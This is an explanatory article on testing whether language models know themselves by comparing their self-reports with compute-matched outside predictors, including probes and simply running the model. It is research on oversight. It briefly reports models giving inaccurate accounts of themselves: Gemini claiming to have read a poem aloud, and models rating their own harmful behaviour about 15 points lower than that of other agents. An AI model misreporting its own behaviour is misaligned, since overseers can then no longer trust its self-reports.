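# Compute-matched outside baselines for testing whether an AI model knows itself

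## Why a claim of self-knowledge needs an outside comparison

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is a program that continues text one piece at a time. People ask these models about the world, and sometimes about the models themselves: how sure they are of an answer, why they gave it, or what they would do in some other situation. A model's answer to a question about itself is a self-report. Developers would like to trust self-reports because asking a model is far easier than analyzing its internal workings. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a broad overview of the field, describes the evidence on whether self-reports can be trusted as mixed, and much of the disagreement depends on what researchers compared the self-reports with.

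A small example shows the problem. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, asked Google's Gemini Pro 1.0 to write a short sentence about elephants and then to judge, from that sentence, whether its sampling temperature was high or low. Sampling temperature, which the user sets, controls how random the model's word choices are. With the temperature high, Gemini wrote "Relentless hordes stampeded across flood plains for love hidden in quivering scents", remarked on its unconventional imagery, and correctly answered HIGH. With the temperature low, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth and correctly answered LOW.

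A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To choose the next token, it performs a forward pass, which runs the text so far through the layers of its network. Each layer produces a long list of numbers for every token, called a hidden state, and the last layer ends in a score for each token that could come next. Only then does the software apply the temperature, $T$, picking a token with score $z$ with probability proportional to $e^{z/T}$. If one candidate scores 2 and another scores 0, the first is about 55 times as likely as the second at a temperature of 0.5, but only about 4 times as likely at 1.5, the high setting in the elephant example. A higher temperature therefore makes strange words more likely, and these make the words that follow stranger still.

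The temperature isn't used in the calculation that scores the tokens, so the model can detect it only through its own earlier output, as Comșa and Shanahan point out. But anyone who knows what temperature does could read the sentence about quivering scents and answer HIGH too. Gemini's correct answer is good evidence that the sentence shows the temperature was high, but it isn't evidence that Gemini knows its own settings in some way that a reader doesn't.

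Accuracy alone can't show that a model has what philosophers call privileged access, a way of knowing about itself that others lack. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) illustrates privileged access with hunger. You know that you are hungry without watching yourself, while everyone else has to go by your face, your words or a measurement. Testing for this asymmetry requires scoring a third party on the same questions. A third party is any predictor other than the self-report of the target model (the model that the claim is about), and its score is the outside baseline.

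A baseline can completely change how a result should be interpreted. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) covers twelve model configurations and nine behavioural tests, one of which measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user pushes back, subject by subject. After seeing the exact test questions, each model predicted its own rates. The predictions correlated with the models' actual behaviour at +0.24, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, which on its own looks like a little self-knowledge. But when Blandfort and Pawar asked the same models the same question about "capable AI agents in general", which takes about as much computation as the self-report, the correlation was +0.28. The average of what the other models predicted about themselves did better still, at +0.35, but it takes several models' worth of computation, so it isn't a compute-matched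 baseline.

### Three definitions of introspection

Comșa and Shanahan count Gemini's answer about its temperature as introspection. Under what they call a lightweight definition, a self-report is introspective if it accurately describes something inside the model and that inner state helped cause the report. The temperature report qualifies because the temperature setting affected the sentence Gemini wrote, which in turn affected its answer. Another of Gemini's self-reports does not qualify. When asked to write a poem and describe its creative process, Gemini claimed to have read the poem aloud several times, which it cannot do. It was most likely imitating human writers, with no causal link between the claim and what the network did.

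An experimenter who adopts the lightweight definition can test for self-knowledge without a third party, by varying the model's internal state and checking whether its reports match that state more often than chance. Comșa and Shanahan come close to identifying the problem with this when they note that any model could take over another model's conversation and answer as if it had been there from the start. They worry that the reports may not come from a single continuous entity, and they address this by having the model write the sentence and judge it in one response. But their observation is an equally good reason to doubt that the model that wrote the sentence can judge it any better than its readers can.

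*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) defines introspection by comparison with a second model. A model M1 accesses a fact by introspection if M1 reports the fact correctly and a stronger model M2, given M1's training data and the same question, does not. M2 may receive the data in its prompt or through fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples. "The second digit of 9 × 4 is 6" fails the test because many models can work it out. "I am GPT-4o from OpenAI" probably fails too, because the name is likely to be in the training data or the prompt. The result for "I am bad at 3-digit multiplication" depends on M1's training. If it included a lot of negative feedback on M1's multiplication, M2 could draw the same conclusion, but otherwise the report might be introspective.

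This is harder to test, because the experimenter needs a capable second model and has to give it the training data. Binder and colleagues used examples of M1's behaviour as a stand-in for the full training data, and found that M1 still predicted itself better than M2 did. But the definition restricts only what M2 knows, not how much computation either model uses. It also does not let M2 run M1 or read what M1 has just written. Gemini's elephant sentence was not in any model's training data, so M2 would have to guess the temperature without the one piece of evidence that settles it. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic raises this objection in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), where he finds both the lightweight definition and Binder and colleagues' definition too weak because neither rules out inferences that anyone could draw from the model's outputs.

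He prefers the definition in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025). It defines introspection as a process that yields information about a model's internal states more reliably than any process that uses equal or less computation and is open to a third party without special knowledge of the situation. The last condition excludes an engineer who set the model's temperature and can look it up. The third party may still read the model's output, prompt the model again, or train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some label from a network's hidden states. A self-report can be imperfect as long as it is more reliable than what such an outsider could get with the same computation. In Song and colleagues' example, a model would pass if it could read its temperature off some internal configuration, while an outsider would need a computationally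 intensive probe to find it.

Judging whether one predictor is more reliable than another requires a measure. The simplest is accuracy, the share of correct answers, but it can mislead when one answer is common. Binder and colleagues point out that if a model completes number sequences with an even number 80% of the time, always guessing "even" is 80% accurate. When a predictor gives graded scores, researchers often use AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

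Song and colleagues argue for their definition with an example. An experimenter takes a sleeping patient's temperature, wakes the patient, holds up the thermometer and asks whether the patient has a fever. The patient reads it and answers correctly. The fever caused the reading, which caused the answer, so the lightweight definition counts this as introspection. Intuitively it isn't, since anybody in the room could have read the thermometer. Gemini's sentence about elephants is like the thermometer, because anyone who reads it can use it to judge the sampling temperature. When Song and colleagues ran the comparison on newer models, the model that wrote a sentence judged its sampling temperature no better than other models did.

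The intuition alone does not settle the question. Comșa and Shanahan can reply that, according to one respectable family of theories, people know their own minds the same way they know other people's, so requiring privileged access may hold a machine to a standard humans can't meet. They also note that a model could reason about the sentence in a hidden inner monologue, which would look much more like human introspection. Song and colleagues answer that hiding the monologue makes no important practical difference, because an outsider could still prompt the model and assess the text.

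That practical argument is the stronger one. An overseer asks a model about itself to learn something that an external evaluator would miss or would need more computation to find. If the evaluator does equally well with the same computation, the overseer can use the evaluator and gains nothing from the self-report. Relying on the self-report may even leave the overseer worse off. Blandfort and Pawar found that on harmful behaviours, models' predictions about themselves were about 15 percentage points lower than their predictions about AI agents in general. For oversight, then, the definition based on equal computation is the right one, whatever one thinks about the word "introspection".

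Belinda Li's *Introspective Interpretability* uses a similar test but specifies the resources on both sides. A model M1 must explain itself better than another model M2 can, when M2 has equivalent resources for training and answering and has access to M1's inputs and outputs. Li points out that if M1 gets its answer by running itself and looking at the result, it has no privileged access, because M2 could do the same by running M1.

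### The observers in Nisbett and Wilson

Psychologists used the same control half a century ago. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) collected experiments in which people explained their own behaviour incorrectly. In one, students memorised word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and later had to name a detergent, among other things. On average, the pairs raised the frequency of the intended answers, such as Tide, from 10% to 20%. The students almost never mentioned the pairs when explaining their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it. Nisbett and Wilson then described the study to people who had not taken part and asked them which pairs would influence which answers. These outsiders' guesses agreed with the students' accounts, but neither corresponded to the real effects.

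A second experiment, by Nisbett and Bellows, is more useful here because the self-reports were right in one part. Participants read a long job application from a woman who wanted to be a crisis counsellor. The experimenters varied five facts about her, such as whether she was attractive, had superb grades or had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. Participants rated her on four qualities and said how each fact had affected each rating. Observers never saw the application and only answered general questions, such as how someone's good looks would influence their opinion.

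For ratings of intelligence, participants' accounts correlated at .94 with the true effects, and the observers' guesses correlated at .98. The participants could have been this accurate without self-knowledge, because everyone in that culture has a decent theory of what makes a person seem intelligent. For the other three ratings, the participants' correlations lay between −.31 and .14, and the observers did about as badly. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that a report should count as awareness only if it is more accurate than the guesses of observers who have just a general description of the situation.

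Their conclusion about people is much less secure than their method. Each of those correlations is based on only five facts, so the gap between .94 and .98 means little. Replying in the same journal, Smith and Miller objected to the statistical tests, reanalysed the Nisbett and Bellows data and found clear evidence of introspective access. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (2025) gave observers more information. Each observer saw one participant's actual choices and tried to work out how that participant had weighed the options. Participants still described their own decision process more accurately than the observers did. Critics and defenders of human introspection have thus used the same kind of test.

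The test also applies to training. *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind*, a psychology paper about teaching people to introspect, notes that anyone who claims to have improved people's access to their own minds must show that those people haven't merely become better at inference. Fine-tuning a model to describe itself raises the same question of whether the model has gained better access to its own states or only become better at inferring them.

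### How much one baseline can settle

The definition from Song and colleagues contains the word "any", and this makes the evidence lopsided. Write $R$ for reliability and $C$ for computational cost. A claim of privileged access then says that

$$R_{\text{self}} > R_p \quad \text{for every outside process } p \text{ with } C_p \le C_{\text{self}}.$$

A claim of self-knowledge is false if any outside process within the compute limit matches the self-report. Beating outside baselines supports the claim, and stronger baselines give stronger support, but this can't prove the claim because a process nobody has tried might still match the self-report.

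*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) shows that a simple outside comparison can defeat a claim of introspection. Earlier researchers had computed labels from a model's hidden states, found that the model could learn to predict them, and taken this as a sign of introspection. Singh and colleagues trained linear probes on the input alone, before the network had processed it in context. The probes predicted the labels as well as the model did or better, so the task did not require introspection.

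A defeat of this kind applies only to the report in question. Singh and colleagues note that their probes do not show that every version of such a test must fail. The accuracy at which a tie occurs also matters. Nisbett and Bellows found one tie near perfect accuracy, where a shared theory explains the correct report, and three near zero, where there was no correct report to explain.

Evidence that supports self-knowledge depends heavily on which outside observers the experimenter allows. Singh and colleagues discuss an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned models to make choices according to random hidden preferences, which the models could then report fairly well. An observer limited to a single conversation cannot guess these preferences, so the models have privileged access compared with that observer. But an observer who can sample many of the model's choices can estimate the preferences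 statistically, as the researchers did to measure them, and may outperform the self-reports, depending on how much compute the sampling takes. Singh and colleagues would not count even a clear win for the self-reports as introspection in the strong sense, which also requires the model to represent its own states as such.

Without an outside comparison, the question of whether a model knows itself stays open. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) states that its results neither support nor deny privileged access in the original model, and that testing for it would mean training a different model to predict the original's responses. When a study does report a self-advantage, meaning the self-report's score minus that of the best outside baseline, the figure is best read as an upper bound, because adding another eligible baseline can lower it or leave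 it unchanged but can't raise it.

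## Deciding what counts as equal cost

Under Song and colleagues' definition, a self-report shows privileged access only if it beats every third party that uses no more computation. Anyone who applies the definition has to decide which computation to count for each side. It is best to write this down before the experiment, because the choice can reverse the result, and a researcher who has already seen the scores may come to favour the option that suits them.

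People easily mistake extra computation for a special ability. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024), in *AI Agents That Matter*, re-ran three published systems that write code by calling a language model many times to debug its work, explore alternatives or reflect on its mistakes. They also tried simply calling the model again, up to five times, whenever its code failed the example tests, raising the temperature slightly. Retrying was about as accurate as the best of the three systems, one of which cost over 50 times as much. The papers proposing those systems had not compared them with simple retrying.

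A self-report could also be more accurate just because it used more compute. If the target model reasons for 2,000 tokens before describing itself, while the third party has to answer immediately, the reasoning may explain the whole difference in accuracy.

### What goes into the account

Every predictor uses computation on each question to read the prompt, reason if it does so, and write the answer. Most also need one-off computation, such as training. A trained predictor needs labels, which are records of what the target model actually did, and someone has to run the target at least once to get each label. Researchers also use computation when they try out prompts, examples, layers or settings and keep the best.

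Let $c_p$ be the running cost of predictor $p$, $F_p$ the sum of its one-off costs, and $Q$ the number of questions it will answer. Its cost per question is then

$$C_p = c_p + \frac{F_p}{Q}.$$

The self-report's cost follows the same formula, since researchers may have trained the target to describe itself or searched for a good way of asking. A third party with higher one-off costs but a lower running cost comes within the limit once

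$$Q \ge \frac{F_p - F_{\text{self}}}{c_{\text{self}} - c_p}.$$

Kapoor and colleagues estimated a threshold of this kind on HotPotQA, a set of questions that require information from several documents. They searched for settings and short sets of prompt examples that would lower the running cost while keeping accuracy about the same. The search cut that cost by 53% with GPT-3.5 and by 41% with Llama-3-70B. The savings covered the cost of the search after 1,350 tasks, so a comparison over only 1,000 tasks would have shown a net loss.

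Whether a computation is counted at all can matter just as much. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary training on text with distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher model's outputs, much as a third party learns from records of the target. The comparison was made four ways, counting the computation used to train the teacher, the computation used to produce the outputs the student learned from, both, or neither. When the teacher's training was counted, ordinary training always gave the better model for the same total computation. When the teacher already existed and its training was not counted, distillation gave the better model, up to an amount of computation that grew with the student's size.

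A sensible convention for tests of self-knowledge is to ignore the original training of existing models, on both sides, but to count the training of any model built from scratch to act as the third party. The labels a predictor learns from also count toward its total, but the labels the experimenter uses for scoring count toward no one's, because the test needs them whoever is answering.

The size of the test set is a poor choice for $Q$ because it depends mostly on how long the researchers wanted the study to be. A developer who expects to question a model ten million times should divide by ten million, even if the test has 500 questions. Someone making a general claim about a model has no natural value of $Q$ to use, so they should report the value at which the verdict changes.

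### Counting operations

Compute is usually measured in floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives the approximation that is now standard. In a forward pass, each of a model's $N$ parameters (the numbers it learned in training) is used in one multiplication and one addition per token, so the pass takes about $2N$ operations per token. Training adds a backward pass, which computes how to adjust the parameters and takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, bringing the total to about $6N$ per token.

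The $6N$ shortcut is accurate enough for ordinary cases. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) gives a fuller count for six models with 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters, and its totals are 0.99 to 1.10 times the $6N$ figure. *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for methods of predicting how models improve with scale, still uses the factor of 6, with separate terms for attention and vocabulary. An error of 10% rarely matters when predictors differ in compute by a factor of ten or a million, but several common situations produce larger errors.

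The $2N$ rule undercounts compute on long inputs because attention, the step in which each token draws on the tokens before it, takes more compute per token as the text grows. Kaplan and colleagues add a term for attention equal to twice the number of layers times the context length times the width of the hidden states, and *CWM* (2025), the technical report on a code-generation model, derives a matching figure. For an 8-billion-parameter model with 32 layers of width 4,096, attention adds only 0.2% at 120 tokens, but at about 61,000 tokens it uses as much compute as everything else. Smaller models reach that point at shorter lengths. Busbridge and colleagues dropped the $2N$ rule partly for this reason, as they were training small models on sequences of 4,096 tokens.

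Caching reduces the compute needed when many questions share the same opening text. Software can store the results of processing that text, so that the model processes only the new tokens. Suppose a third party's prompt begins with 10,000 tokens of examples of the target's behaviour. An 8-billion-parameter model needs about $1.6 \times 10^{14}$ operations to process them, and with caching it does this once instead of for every question. Each new token must still attend to the stored ones, which at this length increases the compute per new token by about a third.

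Prices are a poor guide to these operation counts. *EnvOpt* (2026), a paper on automatically improving the environments that AI agents work in, lists prices for a model called gpt-5.6-luna. Cached input costs a tenth as much as uncached input. Output costs six times as much as uncached input, although reading a token and writing one take about the same number of operations.

A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only part of its network, so $N$ should be the number of parameters active for that token. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, counts operations per active parameter when it compares models, because one of them uses only half its parameters on each token.

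That paper also helps to estimate how much computation low-rank fine-tuning, or LoRA, requires. LoRA freezes a model's original parameters and trains small matrices added to them. The paper divides the backward pass into a calculation for the parameters and a calculation for the hidden states, each requiring about as much computation as a forward pass. LoRA avoids nearly all of the parameter calculation, but the error signal still has to pass back through the frozen layers. LoRA therefore takes about $4N$ operations per token, only a third less than full fine-tuning, even if the added matrices are tiny. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) used LoRA for a 70-billion-parameter model and full fine-tuning for most of its 8-billion-parameter models. By this estimate, the larger model still took about six times as much computation per training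 token as the fully fine-tuned smaller ones.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts, can take more compute than $6N$ per token. *Neural Thickets* (2026) counts $8N$ per token for GRPO and $14N$ for PPO, two widely used methods. Both methods also run a reference model, and PPO trains a second network.

Outsiders don't know $N$ for many commercial models. *Inverse Scaling* (2023), a study of tasks on which larger models do worse, estimates training operations for every model it covers except GPT-4, for which the numbers were not available. If the same model gives the self-report and acts as the third party, $N$ cancels and the experimenter only has to compare tokens. Blandfort and Pawar made this kind of comparison when they asked about "capable AI agents in general". When the comparison is between two different models of unknown size, nobody knows whether it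 was compute-matched.

### A worked example

Suppose that the target model has 8 billion parameters and that each self-report takes 120 tokens, counting both the question and the answer. The self-report then costs

$$2 \times (8 \times 10^9) \times 120 \approx 1.9 \times 10^{12} \text{ operations}.$$

The table compares this with several third parties. The fine-tuned predictor is another 8-billion-parameter model, trained on 30,000 examples, the same number Binder and colleagues used to train models to predict themselves. Each example is assumed to be 100 tokens long. The table leaves out the cost of labels.

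| Predictor | Operations per question | Relative to the self-report |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report, 8 billion parameters | $1.9 \times 10^{12}$ | 1 |
| Predictor with 70 billion parameters | $1.7 \times 10^{13}$ | 8.75 |
| Linear probe on averaged input embeddings | $5 \times 10^{5}$ | about 1/4,000,000 |
| Linear probe on a middle layer | about $1 \times 10^{12}$ | about 1/2 |
| Fine-tuned predictor, 1,000 questions | $1.5 \times 10^{14}$ | 76 |
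| Fine-tuned predictor, 10 million questions | $1.9 \times 10^{12}$ | 1.0075 |

Within the limit, the 70-billion-parameter model could process only 13 tokens, too few to read most questions. The experimenter could instead let the target use 1,050 tokens, for example by reasoning before it answers, or leave the budgets unequal and take the difference into account when interpreting the result. If the larger model loses despite having almost nine times the computation, that supports the claim of self-knowledge. If it wins, the result doesn't refute the claim, because the extra computation may be the reason.

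The probe on input embeddings takes very little compute. An input embedding is the vector the model looks up for a token before any layer processes it. The probe averages 120 of these vectors, each 4,096 numbers long, which takes about 490,000 additions, and then multiplies the average by its weights, which takes about 8,000 more operations. Producing its labels takes far more compute. If each label takes one run of the target on 120 tokens, 1,000 labels take as much compute as 1,000 self-reports. The probe therefore comes within the limit set by an untrained self-report only once it has answered about as many questions as it had labels.

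A probe on a middle layer takes roughly half a forward pass of compute, because the target has to process the question through half of its layers. If the target is answering the question anyway, its hidden states already exist, and the probe adds only about 8,000 operations. An experimenter who counts only the compute the probe adds must do the same for the self-report, which can continue from the cached conversation and needs compute only for the new tokens.

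Fine-tuning shows how far the verdict can depend on $Q$. Training the predictor takes

$$6 \times (8 \times 10^9) \times (30{,}000 \times 100) \approx 1.4 \times 10^{17} \text{ operations}.$$

Training uses 75 times as much compute per question as a self-report if it is spread over 1,000 questions, but less than 1% as much if it is spread over 10 million. Collecting the 30,000 labels, at one run of the target each, would add 40% to the training compute. If each label were a rate of behaviour that took ten runs to estimate, collecting the labels would take four times as much compute as the training.

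Even at 10 million questions, this predictor is slightly over the limit. A predictor of the same size as the target that processes the same number of tokens will always use more total compute than an untrained self-report, because it also has to be trained. The experimenter can allow a tolerance, say 5%, which this predictor would meet after about 2.1 million questions, counting the compute for labels. A 4-billion-parameter predictor trained on the same examples would come within the limit after about 135,000 questions without any tolerance. If the researchers have also fine-tuned the target on the same examples to describe itself, a predictor of the same size needs the same one-off compute, and the comparison no longer depends on $Q$.

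An outside baseline may use as much inference compute as the target uses to produce its self-report, so letting the target reason longer also raises the baseline's limit. If the limit is high enough, the baseline can run the target and observe what it does.

### Hardware, special knowledge and low-level states

Song and colleagues distinguish computational cost from cost in general. A system that does the same calculation as another on less efficient hardware costs more to run but has the same computational cost.

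Two designs that need almost the same number of operations can differ widely in cost. In *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024) worked out how best to size a model when developers pay for using it as well as training it. They considered a 70-billion-parameter model sized by an older rule that ignores the cost of use, and assumed that it would process 2 trillion tokens in its lifetime. The model needed only 1.3% more operations than the design with the fewest operations, but it cost 36% more than the cheapest design. Generating text one token at a time leaves most of a chip's capacity idle. Sardana and colleagues assumed that chips work at 1% of capacity while generating text and at 50% during training.

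Operations are the right unit for a claim about what a model can know about itself, because the answer shouldn't change when a cloud provider cuts its prices. Money is the better unit for a company deciding whether to buy a monitoring tool or just ask the model. Kapoor and colleagues make the same distinction between research and procurement. Their example is Mixtral 8x7B, a mixture-of-experts model that in June 2024 cost twice as much as Llama 2 13B from one provider, although the two looked about equal on a chart based on active parameters.

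The definition also restricts the comparison to third parties "without special knowledge of the situation", a phrase that Song and colleagues do not explain. It can't be meant to exclude every predictor that has seen examples of the target's behaviour, since the third party in their own example uses a probe. That reading would also rule out almost every trained baseline. The requirement to match compute suggests a workable rule. A third party may use anything it learns by observing, running or probing the target, as long as that work counts towards its compute, but it may not use an answer supplied by someone who already knew it.

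Song and colleagues would also let researchers exclude some internal states from the definition. They say that a model's shortcut for finding the value of a single neuron intuitively would not count as introspection, plausibly because the state is too low-level, but they don't say where low-level states end. Researchers who use this exclusion should therefore name the excluded states in advance. Otherwise, they could use it to dismiss any positive result.

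### Matching data, size or access instead

Experimenters can hold more than computation equal. In most published comparisons, researchers have matched the training examples or the size of the models rather than the number of operations. Singh and colleagues, for instance, gave their probes as many examples as the model had in its prompt. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which tests explanations of model behaviour, describes the standard test as training two models on identical data about the target. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, used outside models "of comparable size".

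Each kind of matching supports a different claim. When a model trained to predict its own behaviour gets better at it, researchers may want to know whether it learned anything beyond what the examples would teach any model. Equal data is the right control for that, ideally with equal training computation too. Equal size helps test whether the target won only because it is more capable, but only roughly, because models of the same size can differ a lot in ability. Models of equal size can also use different amounts of computation. An 8-billion-parameter model uses about eight times as much to process 1,000 tokens as to process 120.

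Matching information means deciding what the third party may see. The lowest level of access is text. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside assessment of AI companies, defines black-box access as the ability to query a model and observe its outputs without inspecting its internals, and calls this typical of current third-party evaluations. Some interfaces also provide output probabilities, which show how strongly the model favoured each possible token. The highest level includes activations, the numbers the model's layers produce as it runs, such as its hidden states.

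More access doesn't always help a third party much. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) compares ways of predicting whether a language model will be sensitive to shortcuts in physics problems. A check that only sent the model two queries reached an AUC of 0.668, and a classifier that read the model's written reasoning reached 0.599. A predictor based on entropy, which measures how spread out the output probabilities are, reached 0.727, and a probe on hidden states reached about 0.76. But with only 135 families of problems, the 95% interval for the probe's lead over entropy ran from −0.074 to +0.141, so the activations may have added nothing beyond entropy. The probe's lead would have looked much larger if the comparison had included only the text-based methods.

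*The Attribution Blind Spot* (2026), a paper on detecting when a model relies on memory instead of a document it has been given, sorts its baselines into tiers. The baselines in one tier, called "access-matched", get the same input as the method under test.

Two definitions of privileged access also differ in what the outside observer can see. Aoki and colleagues say that a model has strict privileged access to a quantity if the model can use it but an observer who knows only the input and output texts can't reliably recover it. Their test is harder to pass than Song and colleagues' in that it sets no limit on the observer's computation, but easier in that the observer can't see probabilities or activations. Suppose a model could report the exact probability it had given to its last word. It might pass Aoki and colleagues' test, because an observer with only the text of one conversation couldn't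 recover that number, but it would fail Song and colleagues', because a third party with access to the output probabilities could read the number directly.

For oversight, the third party should get the same access to the model as the overseer, and as much compute as the self-report uses. The same self-report can therefore be useful to one overseer and redundant for another. A developer can read its own model's activations, so it should trust a self-report only if it beats a probe. An auditor with black-box access can't use a probe, and might learn something from the same self-report. A claim about the model itself, with no particular overseer in mind, must hold even when the third party has the highest level of access.

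Matching operations is not especially difficult, and researchers in other areas already do it. In *Loopholing All the Way*, Deschenaux, Ilieva and colleagues (2026) compared ways of training language models that refine a whole text over several steps. Some of the methods need an extra forward pass on about 90% of training steps. By the rules above, that raises the average number of operations per token from $6N$ to $7.8N$, so a fair comparison would give those methods about 23% fewer steps. Deschenaux and colleagues did train those methods for fewer steps, so that the total computation was similar.

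When researchers haven't matched operations, readers can often estimate them from the model sizes and the number of tokens. Sometimes the mismatch doesn't affect the conclusion. Singh and colleagues' input probes used as many labelled examples as the model and far fewer operations per question, so their success also counts against the self-report under a compute limit. Li and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter model to explain a smaller one. The smaller model explained itself better with less compute, so its advantage can't be due to extra computation.

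## Running the target model as the baseline

The simplest third party runs the target model and looks at what it does. You can give the model a choice between option A and option B and read which letter it outputs. Researchers who test self-prediction already do this, because they need the target's actual behaviour to score its self-reports. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that running the model would answer their questions without any self-report.

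A self-report can hardly do better than tie with this third party on accuracy. At temperature 0, running the target again gives the same output as the run that supplied the correct answer, apart from small numerical differences. To show privileged access, the self-report therefore has to use less compute than running the target.

### When asking costs less than running

Suppose the prompt has $p$ tokens and the target's output has $L$ tokens. If the target has $N$ parameters, running it takes about

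$$2N(p + L) \text{ operations}.$$

To ask about the output instead, an experimenter shows the target the same prompt, adds a question of $q$ tokens and gets a one-token answer. That takes about

$$2N(p + q + 1) \text{ operations}.$$

Asking takes less compute only when $L > q + 1$. If the answer takes $a$ tokens, including any reasoning, the condition becomes $L > q + a$.

One prompt from Binder and colleagues is "Complete this sentence: Near the summits of Mount", which has about 10 tokens. Suppose the target would reply "Fuji". Asking it to predict the second character of that reply adds a question of about 20 tokens. If the target has 8 billion parameters and "Fuji" is one token, running it on the prompt alone takes $1.8 \times 10^{11}$ operations. Asking for the prediction takes $5.0 \times 10^{11}$, nearly three times as many, and the prediction may be wrong.

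Caching doesn't help the self-report meet the definition from Song and colleagues, which requires it to beat every third party that uses the same amount of compute or less. If the experimenter puts the same question before thousands of different prompts, caching brings $q$ close to zero, but asking the model still takes about as much compute as running it.

Binder and colleagues trained models to predict properties such as the first word of a reply, its second character, or whether a number was even. Some prompts call for two sentences of a story, but a third party running the target can stop it as soon as the relevant word appears. A model can't meet Song and colleagues' definition on such questions, even if it predicts itself much better than another model predicts it.

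Asking can, however, take much less computation than running the target when the output is long. Binder and colleagues asked models to name the main character of a 500-word detective story they would write. The story takes about 670 tokens, so running the target to the end takes 695 tokens with the prompt, while asking takes about 60. Asking therefore uses $9.6 \times 10^{11}$ operations instead of $1.1 \times 10^{13}$, a reduction of more than 90%. The reduction is smaller when the prompt is long, because both methods have to process it. After a 10,000-token prompt, asking about the same story would use only 6% fewer operations.

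### Long responses and self-simulation

Binder and colleagues' models did poorly on the questions where asking for a prediction could have saved computation. Besides the main character's name, the models tried to predict whether a film review they wrote would be positive or negative, and how many words they would use to explain photosynthesis. Most did no better than always guessing the most common answer. Binder and colleagues left these properties out of their main comparison because testing for a self-advantage is pointless when a model can't predict itself at all.

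They suggest that self-simulation would explain the pattern. When a model answers a question about its own reply, its earlier layers may compute what the reply would be, and its later layers may then compute the property. In the example above, a middle layer would compute "Fuji" and a later one would extract "u". A single forward pass has enough layers for that. But the 300th word of a story depends on the 299 before it, and the model normally needs hundreds of forward passes to produce them. The trained GPT-4o had difficulty predicting even the third word of its output, which fits this account.

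If models predict themselves this way, producing a correct self-report about a short reply already involves running the target, plus extra work to extract the property. We would therefore expect running the target alone to take less compute.

The evidence for self-simulation is indirect, because Binder and colleagues did not examine the networks' internals. Other researchers have found that some facts about a long response are available before the model writes it. *LARFT* (2026), a paper on getting models to follow length instructions, reports that information about a response's final length can be probed from the hidden state at the first generated token, mainly from around the tenth layer on. *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (2025) also reports that probes can predict attributes of a response from its beginning. Yet when base models were asked to predict the lengths of their own responses,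 their answers had almost no correlation with the true lengths, and most fine-tuned models did only slightly better. Their failure to predict length therefore can't be due only to the impossibility of simulating hundreds of tokens in one pass, because at least some of the information is already there and the models don't report it.

These probes are also a strong third party. Reading the hidden state at the first token takes $p + 1$ tokens of computation, which is less than asking the model. With 1,000 labels from 500-word stories, the probe would need about 20,000 questions to save as much computation as the labels required.

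A third party can often get the answer from the start of the response, without a probe. The table gives estimates for prompts that Binder and colleagues published, on the assumption that a review's sentiment is clear within 25 tokens and a main character's name appears within the first 20 tokens of a story. To place a paragraph in the top length band ("more than 20" words), the third party needs only the first 21 words.

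| Question about the output | Tokens to ask | Tokens to run in full | Tokens to run until the answer appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second character of a one-word reply | 31 | 11 | 11 |
| Sentiment of a 100-word review | 76 | 175 | 70 |
| Main character of a 500-word story | 60 | 695 | 45 |
| Length band of a short paragraph | 59 | 115 | 43 |

In all four cases, a partial run takes less compute than asking the target. The difference is small for the review, and it disappears if the third party needs a model as large as the target to judge the sentiment, which would add about 45 tokens. The comparison therefore depends on how much of the output the target has to produce before the answer is clear. Privileged access is possible on questions about how a story ends or exactly how long it is, but much less so on questions that the opening lines answer.

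*The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025) contains a similar case. Models struggled to predict whether they would refuse a request, and larger models were not consistently better. A refusal usually shows in the first few words, so a third party could run the model on the request and stop there, using less compute than it takes to ask the model for a prediction.

A third party could also run a smaller copy of the target. A copy with a twelfth of the parameters could write the whole detective story with roughly the compute the target uses to answer a question about it. However, the copy might not choose the same main character, and if it were distilled for this purpose, the compute used to train it would also have to be counted.

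### Predicting rates and the outcome of long reasoning

A third party may need several runs to estimate how often a model does something. With the prompt cached, $k$ runs take about $2N(p + kL)$ operations, so asking the model takes fewer operations when $kL > q + a$.

Zeng, Assis and Wang include such questions in a benchmark of nine tasks (*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, 2026). In one example, they asked Claude Opus 4.7 how likely its code for a small programming problem was to call any of Python's common built-in functions. Opus reasoned that it would very likely use "max" and answered 0.92. Only one of its five sampled programs called such a function, a rate of 0.20. The score on this task is 1 minus the squared error, so Opus received 0.48.

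A single run would probably have done better. The third party could answer 1 if the program contained such a function and 0 if it didn't. With a true rate of 0.20, the average score would be 0.84. For any true rate $r$, it is $1 - r(1 - r)$, which is never below 0.75. One short program also takes fewer tokens than the question and the reasoning that Opus wrote. Zeng and colleagues chose this example to illustrate a failure, so it is weak evidence of how Opus does in general. Still, the single run is a useful baseline for any question about rates.

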